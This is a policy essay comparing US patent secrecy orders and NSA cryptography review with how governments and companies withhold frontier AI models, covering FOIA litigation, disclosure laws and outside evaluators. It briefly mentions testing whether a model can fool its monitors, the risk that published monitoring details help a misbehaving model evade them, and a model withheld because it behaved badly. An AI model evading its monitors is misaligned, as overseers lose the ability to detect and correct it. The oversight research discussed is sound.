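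The totals add up from one year to the next, so the Patent Office is probably counting consistently, and they are good enough to show trends such as the growth in orders since 2020. In fiscal 2013, private inventors received about 15% of new orders, according to figures the Federation of American Scientists obtained that year. Their share has since been about half in some years and was zero in 2024.

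The zero is puzzling, because that year the Patent Office also reported 102 new Type III orders, the strict type that is often imposed on private inventors. Both numbers could be right, since an invention can involve government money without its owner having a security agreement, but nobody outside the government can check.

The totals can't be used to judge whether any order was justified, because they count an order on a missile decoy the same as one on an inflatable boat. The Federation complained in 2011 that the statistics had no "figure of merit" to confirm that the orders were valid. In 2013 it called them "opaque and unrevealing" because they did not show whether inventors had appealed or what harm the orders had done. It also noted that an order requires only that disclosure be "detrimental" to national security, a lower standard than the "damage" that officials must expect before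 they classify a document. A lawful order may therefore cover something the government could not have classified.

The totals also don't show what happened to an invention after its order was lifted. They imply that the government lifted 77 orders in fiscal 2018. When the Federation of American Scientists (2018) asked whether any of those inventions had since received patents, the Patent Office replied that it had no record of any. De Rassenfosse and colleagues later traced some formerly secret inventions to patents, but only decades after the inventors had applied.

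### The framework nobody outside can read

Secrecy orders keep individual inventions secret, but anyone can read the rules for the orders in Section 181, the regulations and the examiners' manual. The current list of sensitive technologies is not public. The federal review of frontier models is closer to the reverse. The public knew within hours in June that Anthropic had lost two models, but the government has not published the framework it now uses to review new ones.

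The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Executive Order 14409 classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the framework being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

Some of the contents leaked the next day. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. While the government has a model, officials must store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it. So the framework seems to require officials to keep careful records, but not to publish them.

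*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and the fact that the document is still changing. National security is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. A developer who knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. It is much harder to see what an enemy would gain from knowing which office makes the decision or when the 30 days begin. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell there was "no good reason to hide how the program works."

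The argument about a changing document is weaker still. Anthropic and OpenAI revise their safety frameworks often and publish each version with a date.

Semafor suggests, more charitably, that the government has little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. On this view, the review mostly gives officials a head start on new hacking capabilities, which any government would want to keep private. This may well be true, but it only explains why the findings are secret. The government could publish the rules without revealing the findings.

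### What the lawsuit revealed

On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a FOIA request for the framework, the list of trusted partners and the legal authority for the programme. It sued on September 1, arguing in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the value of the records was "measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the review.

On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. But an agency that withholds records in a FOIA lawsuit generally has to describe each one in an index, and Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) had asked for one. The index, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), reveals a fair amount about the withheld records.

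The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. In another 28 records, mostly emails, officials told AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before its release. The earliest is from June 25, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The government cited a draft of an executive order from May 24 as the programme's legal authority, but withheld the draft as privileged.

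The government also claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, under an exemption for classified information. This seems to conflict with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the framework later, or it may repeat the classified threshold. If the threshold is the problem, they could black it out and release the rest, but they say that no releasable part can be separated out. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

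The index shows that a government can describe a secret record without revealing its contents, but Protect Democracy had to sue to get the index.

### What critics want published

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) has 28 signatories, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accept that the government may need to withhold some parts of the framework but want it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. They also worry that sharing the framework only with the largest companies will entrench those companies. Small laboratories have reason to be concerned, since Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

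In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, and points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds with secret methods. The government published the encryption strength, in bits, that triggered its rules, so sellers could tell in advance whether they needed a licence. It kept its assessment techniques classified.

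AI has no measure as simple as bit length. The usual candidate is the amount of computing used in training, for instance 10²⁶ operations, which a developer knows before training starts. But De Mooy warns that a developer can stay below a threshold like this, or add dangerous abilities after training with relatively little computing. She would use a public threshold only to decide which models to examine, and use tests to judge whether they are dangerous.

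She also wants a time limit on each review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. Every review would end in an outcome from a fixed list, such as release with conditions or a limited delay. Each year the government would publish how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Secrecy-order totals don't include duration or outcome, but publishing both for model reviews would at least let outsiders tell whether the reviews usually block models or clear them.

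The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the government publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The government says it withholds the partners' names because they come from companies' confidential customer lists. Published criteria would let a hospital, for example, see whether it qualified without revealing those names.

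### Disclosure laws that reach unreleased models

State and European rules already require some reporting on models that the public can't use. Most of it goes to officials.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the framework must cover how the company secures unreleased weights and governs internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

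Those summaries are confidential, and the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law, so nobody can obtain them through a records request as the Federation did with records on secrecy orders. A developer has to publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, so a model that never leaves the company could appear only in the confidential summaries. The law firm ZwillGen notes that developers can also redact the documents they do publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

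New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and works in much the same way. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it can cover models that are not public. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and limited the heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The new maximum is small for those developers, at less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

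In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, a company's report on a model to the EU's AI Office must describe how the company has used the model, including any use to develop, oversee or evaluate other models (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, finds that neither California nor the EU specifies which facts about internal use a developer must give.

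### Reporting on the model and on the decision

Their own proposal fills that gap with questions about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. For instance, they ask how long a model runs without human direction (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to make the model fool its monitors. They also ask what fraction of internal computing goes to unreleased models, because a sharp rise could mean that AI is doing more of the research.

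Some answers would be risky to publish. A competitor that saw that fraction jump might hurry to automate its own research, and a description of the monitoring could help an attacker or a misbehaving model evade it. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public short summaries and sending the details to regulators or outside auditors under confidentiality agreements.

This would tell outsiders a lot about a withheld model, but not necessarily who decided to withhold it or whether anyone disagreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues would record those things in a decision register. Before a company acts on an important decision, it would write down who supplied the evidence, who made the decision, who challenged it and what they said, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. It would add the outcome later.

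An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary showing that the record exists, who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. If the company left something out of the summary, it would have to say why and for how long. Classification could cover a record's content but never its existence, including for military AI programmes.

The timing matters because a company could otherwise add an objection to the file after a decision, when the objection could no longer affect it. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the register to cover earlier choices, such as which tests to run, because those choices may already have determined the outcome by the time of a release.

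The summary can disclose the decision to withhold a model while staying vague about the capability. A company might still object to disclosing that a record exists, and sometimes this would be sensitive, since a thief could learn where to look from an entry that reads "model withheld, cyber capability". But large developers already announce such things themselves.

### A specimen record

Suppose a company called Larkmoor trains a model, Heron, that is good at attacking the software that runs water-treatment plants. Larkmoor withholds Heron from the public but lets the makers of that software use it to fix their products. Larkmoor's record of this decision might fit on one page.

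| Field | Entry | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Record | No. 3 of 2027, signed January 15, before any use outside the test team | Public |
| Capability | Finds unknown flaws in industrial control software and writes working attacks | Public |
| Evidence | Broke into 9 of 30 test systems without human help; full report attached | Regulator-only |
| Flaws found | 22 unrepaired flaws, with attack code | Secret |
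| Decision-maker | Ruth Hallam, chief executive | Public |
| Dissent | One of five reviewers wanted to send the makers the flaws but not the model; Hallam disagreed and gave written reasons | Public that a reviewer objected and lost; name and arguments regulator-only |
| Permitted users | 40 security staff and 12 software makers; no use for building other models | Numbers and criteria public; names regulator-only |
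| Review date | April 15, 2027 | Public |
| Conditions for release | Makers have repaired the flaws, and outside testers find no general way around Heron's filters in 200 hours | Public |

The record's number and date are public so that people know the decision exists and can ask about it. Numbering the records also makes it easier to notice a missing one. Hallam's name is public so that she can't later attribute the decision to a committee.

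The capability is the hardest field to classify as public or private. Publishing it would show rivals that such a model is possible, but it would also warn people who run water plants. Publishing one sentence about it seems a fair compromise, given that Anthropic published more than 240 pages about Mythos Preview. If even that were dangerous, Larkmoor could delay publication for a stated period while the makers worked on repairs.

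The regulator needs the test report to check Larkmoor's claim, but an attacker could use it to learn which systems are weakest. The list of flaws needs tighter protection because it includes attack code that any reader could use. Only Larkmoor's testers and the maker of each affected product would have copies. The regulator could inspect the list at Larkmoor's offices but shouldn't keep a copy, because a regulator that collected unrepaired flaws from every developer would be an obvious target for hackers.

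Only the regulator keeps the reviewer's name, so that a junior employee can object without worrying about their career. The regulator also keeps the users' names private to protect the software makers from thieves who want a way to reach Heron. The criteria are public, so a thirteenth maker can argue that it should have access.

The review date and release conditions are public so that outsiders can tell if Larkmoor forgets about Heron or quietly changes its standard. The exact tests would stay with the regulator, because otherwise Larkmoor could train Heron to pass them. If Larkmoor misses the April review, it should have to announce that publicly. De Mooy's rule that a model may be released when the review period expires makes sense for a government review, since the developer still has to decide whether release is safe. If the same rule applied to Larkmoor's own hold, a missed review could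 put a dangerous model on sale.

The regulator could rerun Larkmoor's tests to check the evidence, but it would have more trouble finding a model that Larkmoor never registered. The Patent Office can count every secrecy order because it issues them all. A regulator would have to search for unregistered models, perhaps by comparing the register with Larkmoor's computing records.

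## Who can review or overturn the decision

Larkmoor's record shows who made the decision and when the company must review it, but it gives nobody outside the company the power to reverse the decision. An inventor under a secrecy order has a right of appeal, though it is hard to use.

### Petition and appeal

The simplest step is to talk to the defence agency that asked for the order. The USPTO's manual lets inventors approach the agency informally if they think some fact makes the order pointless, such as an earlier publication of the same idea. The agency may also agree to lift the order if the inventor deletes the sensitive part of the application, but the inventor can get a patent only if the rest still explains how to make the invention.

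If talking fails, the inventor can petition the Commissioner of Patents by letter to rescind the order. The petition must disclose any government contract connected with the invention, and an inventor who argues that the information is already public must give full details of the publications. The Patent Office forwards the petition to the defence agency that wanted the order, and that agency decides whether the order was justified.

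After a refusal, the inventor has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who holds a hearing and notifies the inventor and the defence agency. The Secretary is the first official in the process who neither works for the agency nor has to accept its finding. But the Secretary would probably depend on the agency's experts to explain, for example, what a new radar could do for an enemy.

The Patent Office publishes no success rate for these challenges, so nobody outside the government knows how often they work. Its figure of five petitions a year is an estimate of future filings rather than a count. The government rescinded 81 orders in the five years to fiscal 2024. If five petitions were filed each year and all succeeded, they would account for only 25 of those rescissions, so the agencies themselves probably initiated most of them.

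With about 6,500 orders in force, five petitions a year is fewer than one for every thousand orders. Cost is unlikely to explain why so few people petition, since the USPTO estimates that a petition takes three hours of a lawyer's time, or $1,650. Many of the people under orders are contractors who can still sell to the government, so they may have little reason to petition, and others may expect to lose.

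The regulation doesn't require the defence agency to explain why disclosure would be harmful, so the inventor has to guess what to rebut. An inventor under a strict Type III order can't show the invention to an independent expert without permission, and the agency decides those requests too. The inventor also can't build public pressure the way Anthropic did in June.

### How a court can hear a secret case

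Under the Invention Secrecy Act, inventors who want a secrecy order lifted appeal to the Secretary of Commerce rather than a judge. Courts have mostly dealt with secret inventions in disputes over money, where they worked out how to hold a trial while keeping the invention secret.

The main precedent is the Second Circuit's *Halpern v. United States* (1958). In 1941, Otto Halpern had an idea for hiding objects from radar. He developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Radiation Laboratory and applied for a patent in March 1945. The Patent Office imposed a secrecy order within two months, and the order was still in force when he sued for compensation in 1956.

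The government said he had to wait until the order ended. It argued that a public trial would reveal the secret and that no law provided for a closed one. It also invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep military secrets out of a lawsuit. A lower court dismissed the case.

The appeals court disagreed. Judge Waterman reasoned that Congress had given inventors a right to sue and must have foreseen that a public trial would be impossible. If the government could end every such case by claiming secrecy, the right would exist only "at the mercy of government officials." He therefore allowed a trial in camera (behind closed doors), and treated the government as having waived its privilege, if the trial judge thought such a trial carried no serious risk to military secrets.

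Waterman didn't think the practical difficulties were serious. The witnesses already knew about the invention, and a court reporter could get a security clearance. If necessary, the stenographers who were already typing the Navy's letters about the invention could take down the testimony.

Halpern already knew the secret, which gave him a great advantage over Eugene Clift. Clift's secrecy order, on an encryption device, had lasted only from November 1968 to June 1969, but he believed the government had used his design. To prove it, he asked for documents about the government's cipher machines, and the director of the NSA swore that the documents contained military secrets. The trial judge admitted that she couldn't understand the significance of such documents without an independent expert, refused the request and dismissed the case.

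In *Clift v. United States* (1979), the Second Circuit revived the lawsuit but let the refusal stand for the time being. It thought the judge could look for an expert with the necessary clearances. That would not have helped Clift much, because he no longer had a clearance and nobody could have told him what the expert found. The court suggested that he might do best to wait until the machines were obsolete.

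An AI developer that challenged a government block would know its own model, as Halpern knew his invention, so a closed trial about what the model can do should be workable. But like Clift, the developer might be unable to see, and therefore to answer, the government's intelligence about who was trying to misuse the model. The judge would also need an expert who worked for neither side, and many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

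### Stopping speech in advance

An inventor who cares more about publishing than about money could challenge a secrecy order under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, an order that stops people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War.

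*United States v. The Progressive* (1979) tested that hostility in a dispute over a technical secret. The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret no matter who produces it.

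Judge Robert Warren blocked the article in March 1979. He accepted that it was not a set of instructions for building a hydrogen bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly letting it publish might result in nuclear war.

The army lawyer of 1941 had reasoned about patents in much the same way. The magazine at least got to argue its side before a judge. But a comparison like Warren's can justify almost any restraint if the feared disaster is large enough, because its size makes up for its low probability. Lawyers defending a block on an AI model would surely want to make the same comparison.

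They couldn't rely on it heavily. That September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published its article. Only one trial judge's opinion remains, and other courts are free to ignore it.

Courts have tested secrecy orders on private inventors, known as John Doe orders, even less. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 2013 that these orders might be particularly vulnerable to challenge as prior restraints, but that nobody seemed to have brought such a challenge. The Damnjanovics brought a constitutional challenge the next year, and the government lifted their order.

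### Weights, access and research papers

The protection AI would get from the rule against prior restraint depends on what the government tries to stop. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. They have some interest in that answer because they favour restricting dangerous models, but they base their reasoning on an older dispute about encryption.

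In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and export rules required him to get a licence before publishing it. He argued that the rules stopped him from teaching and discussing his own work, and a federal trial court agreed that software could be speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished source code, which programmers read, from object code, which only gives a machine instructions. The case never produced a binding precedent, and courts have since tended to ask how far a piece of software expresses something and how far it just performs a function.

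Weights look much more like object code, because anyone with enough computers can run them but no one can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. A researcher could reply that scientists do study published weights, and that releasing them is a way of sharing a result. That argument is stronger for a small academic model than for a commercial model that writes cyberattacks.

Mark and Scher think that cutting off access to a model that stays on the developer's machines could burden its users' speech, because the First Amendment covers text that people write with a language model's help. They still expect courts to accept a licensing system for releasing or selling access to models, treating it as an administrative prior restraint with proper procedures.

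The Supreme Court described such procedures in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor could hold a film only briefly before going to court, the court had to decide promptly, and the censor had to prove that the film was unprotected. If the same rules applied to AI models, Lutnick's letter of June 12 would probably have been struck down, because he restricted the models "until further notice" and left it to others to sue.

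Research papers have the strongest First Amendment claim. Mark and Scher regard a system for classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint, which the government could defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think university research is firmly protected and company research may be somewhat less so. A paper with working attack code for an unpatched software flaw might meet that test. A paper on a more efficient way to train models probably would not, because someone would first have to use the method to build something dangerous.

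The law of prior restraint does not apply when a company withholds its own work, which accounts for most AI withholding. The First Amendment limits only the government, so an Anthropic researcher whose employer forbids publication has no claim under it.

### The customer who sued

The only reported lawsuit against the June directive relied mainly on a simpler argument than free speech. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, had built its drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Fable 5. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), its developers included Canadians working from Canada, who were covered by the ban on foreign users. On June 23, the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive and said it would also seek an order suspending it in the meantime.

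Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Mayer Brown noted that Legion also argued that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. This second argument was sensible because a court could have accepted it without deciding whether a language model's answers are speech.

No judge ruled on Legion's suit. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the suit once it had its access back, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process."

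That question is still open, as it was after The Progressive's case. When the government drops a restraint that is being challenged, the person who sued gets what they wanted and usually has no reason to continue. The next developer or inventor then starts without a precedent, and Commerce can still argue in another case that its June letter was lawful.

Anthropic was not a party to Legion's suit. When reporters asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership." Anthropic was negotiating for the return of two products at the time, so its tact is understandable. But this means the business best placed to challenge a block may prefer not to, and a customer may have to do it instead.

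### Evaluators inside the companies

When a company makes the decision, outsiders have no order to challenge in court. Their main chance to check the decision is to gain access to the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same first step at OpenAI.

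Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now had such access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's embedded assessors. The two arrangements differ in detail, but neither works like a court.

| | What they may see | What they may publish | What they may stop |
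|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Reports that Anthropic can't veto, though it can require narrow redactions | No power to stop anything announced |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | Their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | No power to stop anything announced |
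| A court hearing a case like Legion's | Evidence from both sides, in closed session if necessary | Its ruling and reasons | A government order, but not a company's own decision to withhold |

METR has published one substantial report under this kind of access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, so readers have to take much of the support for METR's conclusion on trust.

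Even so, METR had seen the evidence and said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Under a secrecy order, if an agency exaggerates the danger of an invention, nobody with access to the file is free to say so.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because bank examiners work for regulators that can order a bank to change its practices. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks being supervised, and that statutes made it binding only later. They propose that AI developers follow the same path, starting with publication, then signing contracts that let an outsider stop a decision, and finally becoming subject to a law.

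In the meantime, they suggest measuring how many decisions a company changed after someone challenged them. A company that invites criticism but never changes anything would score badly. So far, neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's evaluators have published such a figure, which would be more useful than another description of who has access.

### An advocate for release

Nearly all of these checks are meant to identify models that are too dangerous to release. The title of Rosenbacke and colleagues' paper, *Who Can Say No?*, reflects this focus, and none of its three questions is about challenging a decision to withhold. It is natural to worry more about releasing a dangerous model. But withholding a model that could find flaws in hospital software also does some harm, and someone should check whether the reasons for withholding it are good.

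The developer usually has the strongest motive to ask for a review because it loses sales, but it may keep quiet if it depends on officials' goodwill or profits from using the model in-house. Customers like Legion can object to losing a model they already had, but a company that never had access would struggle even to describe what it was missing.

De Mooy's time limit on government reviews would not give anyone the job of arguing for release, and it would not affect a hold that a developer imposed on itself.

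Other secret proceedings do have people with that job. Since 2015, the US court that approves intelligence surveillance has been able to call on outside lawyers with security clearances, who can argue for privacy when only the government would otherwise appear. Britain has used "special advocates" since the late 1990s, mainly in deportation cases that depend on secret intelligence. A special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the person affected, but generally can't discuss the case with that person after seeing the evidence. This would have solved only part of Clift's problem, because the advocate could have examined the documents but couldn't have asked him which details mattered.

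An advocate for release could work in a similar way. At each review of a hold, the advocate would read the test results and press the developer or agency on whether attackers could already get the same help elsewhere, as they could with the flaws in Amazon's report. The advocate could also propose something narrower than a full hold, such as access for hospitals or a filter on one capability. The developer or agency would have to answer in writing, and the public summary of the decision would record that the exchange took place.

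The advocate shouldn't be able to force a release. If a company withholds a model by mistake, it can correct that at the next review, but nobody can recall published weights or undo a cyberattack. Judge Warren's comparison of the two kinds of error is persuasive here, as long as someone tests the claim about how bad the disaster would be.

An advocate for release could also strengthen a side that needs no help, since AI companies already employ large sales teams and answer to investors who want growth. When OpenAI was deciding whether to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, such an advocate would probably have made the decision worse, particularly since the concern was that the model itself behaved badly. So it makes sense to limit the role to government blocks and to holds on models that the developer continues to use. In the second case, the advocate could ask why a model too dangerous for a hospital's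 security team is safe enough for the developer's engineers. The company may have a good answer, such as closer supervision, but it should have to give it.

A company could dismiss an advocate it paid, and a defence agency would be a poor employer for someone whose job was to challenge its decisions. A court or an independent regulator would be a better employer. The advocate's office could also handle secrecy orders, with a cleared engineer reading the agency's reasons on the inventor's behalf. This would add little work, at five petitions a year.

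## Voluntary review of discoveries in cryptography

A discovery can be harder to withhold than a model, because a mathematical idea may fit on a few pages and anyone who understands it can use it. The US government has faced this problem for decades in cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. In the 1970s, university researchers began working on problems that few people outside the NSA had studied. A dispute over two secrecy orders then led to an experiment in which researchers could choose to show the NSA their papers before publication.

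### The orders of 1978

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device to keep intruders out of computers. He had a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF). A foundation linked to the university applied for a patent on the device in October 1977. On April 21, 1978, Davida received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. It allowed him to discuss the device only with government agents. The House Committee on Government Operations heard that the order gave no reason, end date or explanation of how to appeal.

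The secrecy order was hard to enforce at a university. Davida learned of it in a phone call overheard by students waiting to see him. The department secretary might already have sent his technical report to anyone who asked for it. He was supposed to name the people he had sent it to, and he worried that he would have to prove he hadn't leaked it himself.

At about the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a voice scrambler invented by Carl Nicolai and his partners, which would keep eavesdroppers from understanding phone and radio conversations. Time magazine reported that the scrambler cost about $100, far less than its competitors. The inventors had turned down the NSA's offers of research contracts and, later, consulting work.

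Two NSA directorates saw no need to keep the scrambler secret, according to an internal history excerpted under Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). One senior official pointed out that it was too late to "close the door" because so many similar systems were already public. The operations directorate disagreed, and the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, chose secrecy. He later said that the agency should err on the side of national security when uncertain.

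Publicity led the government to lift both orders. Davida's chancellor asked the NSF's director for help, a Milwaukee newspaper printed the story, and within days it was national news. Davida received a one-paragraph cancellation on June 15. Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy, and the Patent Office lifted his order in October. Both men could criticize the orders without describing their inventions. Inman complained that the publicity was excellent advertising for the scrambler, since buyers would want a device good enough to worry the NSA.

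He called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in print, and he set up a board of senior staff to approve future requests. He also said that the NSA would never have sought an order if Davida had published in a journal instead of applying for a patent. This was a problem for the NSA, because most academic cryptographers wanted to publish, and the Invention Secrecy Act gave the agency no power over a paper unless someone also applied for a patent.

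### The committee's findings

In its 1980 report, the House Committee on Government Operations praised the NSA for reducing its secrecy orders to seven, after cancelling 62 in one recent year. But it refused to excuse the Davida order as a middle manager's blunder. The Act makes the head of the agency responsible, so the committee recommended that the NSA's director decide on such orders personally.

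The committee also found that no law, policy or regulation gave the NSA control over cryptographic research, although NSA officials had suggested otherwise to the NSF in 1977. The NSF agreed to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of grant proposals, but an NSF official refused to accept secret reviews that opposed a grant but gave no reason. The NSA likewise told authors that it would rather they didn't publish but couldn't explain why. The committee warned that this would exhaust authors' goodwill.

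The agency had serious concerns about published research, which might show a foreign government that its own codes were weak or teach it how American codes worked. Wallerstein noted in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) that some American encoding equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing codes for use until 2030. A discovery could therefore compromise equipment that the government couldn't quickly replace.

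Martin Hellman of Stanford University thought secrecy would harm the country more than it helped. He had helped invent public-key cryptography, which lets people publish the key for locking messages while keeping the unlocking key private (British government researchers had found the idea earlier, in secret). Hellman argued that the United States, as the most computerised country, had the most to lose from weak civilian codes. He also argued that the NSA had less to lose than it implied, citing an estimate that it could read only 4% of the traffic it intercepted.

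Hellman's argument has held up, since banks and ordinary internet users now depend on strong encryption. Inman later thought he should have worried less about the research, according to *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015), a post on a security company's blog.

### The Study Group

After Inman asked for a dialogue with universities, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, the NSA's general counsel and Davida. None of them obtained a security clearance for the work, so the NSA's lawyer asked them to accept on faith, at least provisionally, that publishing cryptography could sometimes endanger the country.

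They voted seven to one to consider restrictions on that basis, but rejected a compulsory system. They did so because they didn't feel able to judge how much secrecy was necessary, and because they expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

Under the scheme recommended in 1981, the NSA would invite authors to send it their papers when submitting them to a journal. It would return each paper promptly and explain, "to the extent feasible," any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the advice or stay out of the scheme.

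Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working codes. He had told the House committee that microprocessors let people turn an abstract idea into an encryption machine almost overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that it needed controls.

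Events outside the group had given researchers reason to be wary. In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA encryption method, that it wouldn't fund parts of his research. The NSA wanted to pay for them instead. Adleman said he wouldn't take the money because he didn't know what would happen if the NSA tried to classify his results. The NSF approved his grant that December, but he had to let the NSF review any potentially classifiable results before publication.

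### How many papers the NSA saw

Wallerstein reported that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It found security implications in only two, and in both cases everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome. He didn't describe what, if anything, the authors changed.

The NSA still disliked the arrangement. Authors sent papers to the agency and a journal at the same time, so the agency worried that the journal could publish a "blockbuster" before NSA reviewers had finished.

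Pierce (1984) judged the scheme a failure in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, citing a journalist's remark that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. That judgment is hard to reconcile with the 46 papers submitted from a field that published fewer than 100 a year. One possible explanation is that a few cooperative institutions supplied most of them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for instance, routinely sent its cryptography research to the NSA when it sent the work to other experts for comment.

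Pierce attributes the poor participation to researchers' fear of censorship and concern for academic freedom. Researchers also had little to gain, since a reviewer might ask for a change without being able to say what was wrong. When authors did not participate, the NSA threatened to enforce restrictive laws, much as Davida had predicted.

The field was probably also becoming too large for voluntary review. Wallerstein thought cryptography was unusually suited to it because the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and because the NSA understood the subject and seldom saw a troublesome paper. As more companies and universities began working on cryptography, the NSA could no longer count on knowing everyone in the field.

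Older attempts at voluntary censorship also had mixed results. Pierce describes a scheme for American reporters in the First World War that largely failed because other publications printed the same information. In the Second World War, voluntary compliance was generally good under a narrow code that identified which military facts might help the enemy. Cryptographers had no such list, because although the NSA was supposed to define the sensitive areas after consulting cryptographers' professional societies, it could hardly be specific without revealing which ideas worried it.

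### The lattice results of November 2026

AI has revived the problem. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet today, so governments want people to move to newer methods. Many of these use lattice cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems about regular grids of points. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on such problems, with results found by an internal Claude model. One contained a new attack and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026).

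Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that Anthropic had first shown the results to the US government and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers. The panel's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) concluded that the attack did not break the main US lattice standards. The panel expected the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to keep moving to the new methods.

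This was better than the 1981 procedure in two respects. The reviewers saw the work before the public did, which would have addressed the NSA's worry about a blockbuster. They also published their opinion, so readers didn't have to rely on Anthropic's account of its own discovery.

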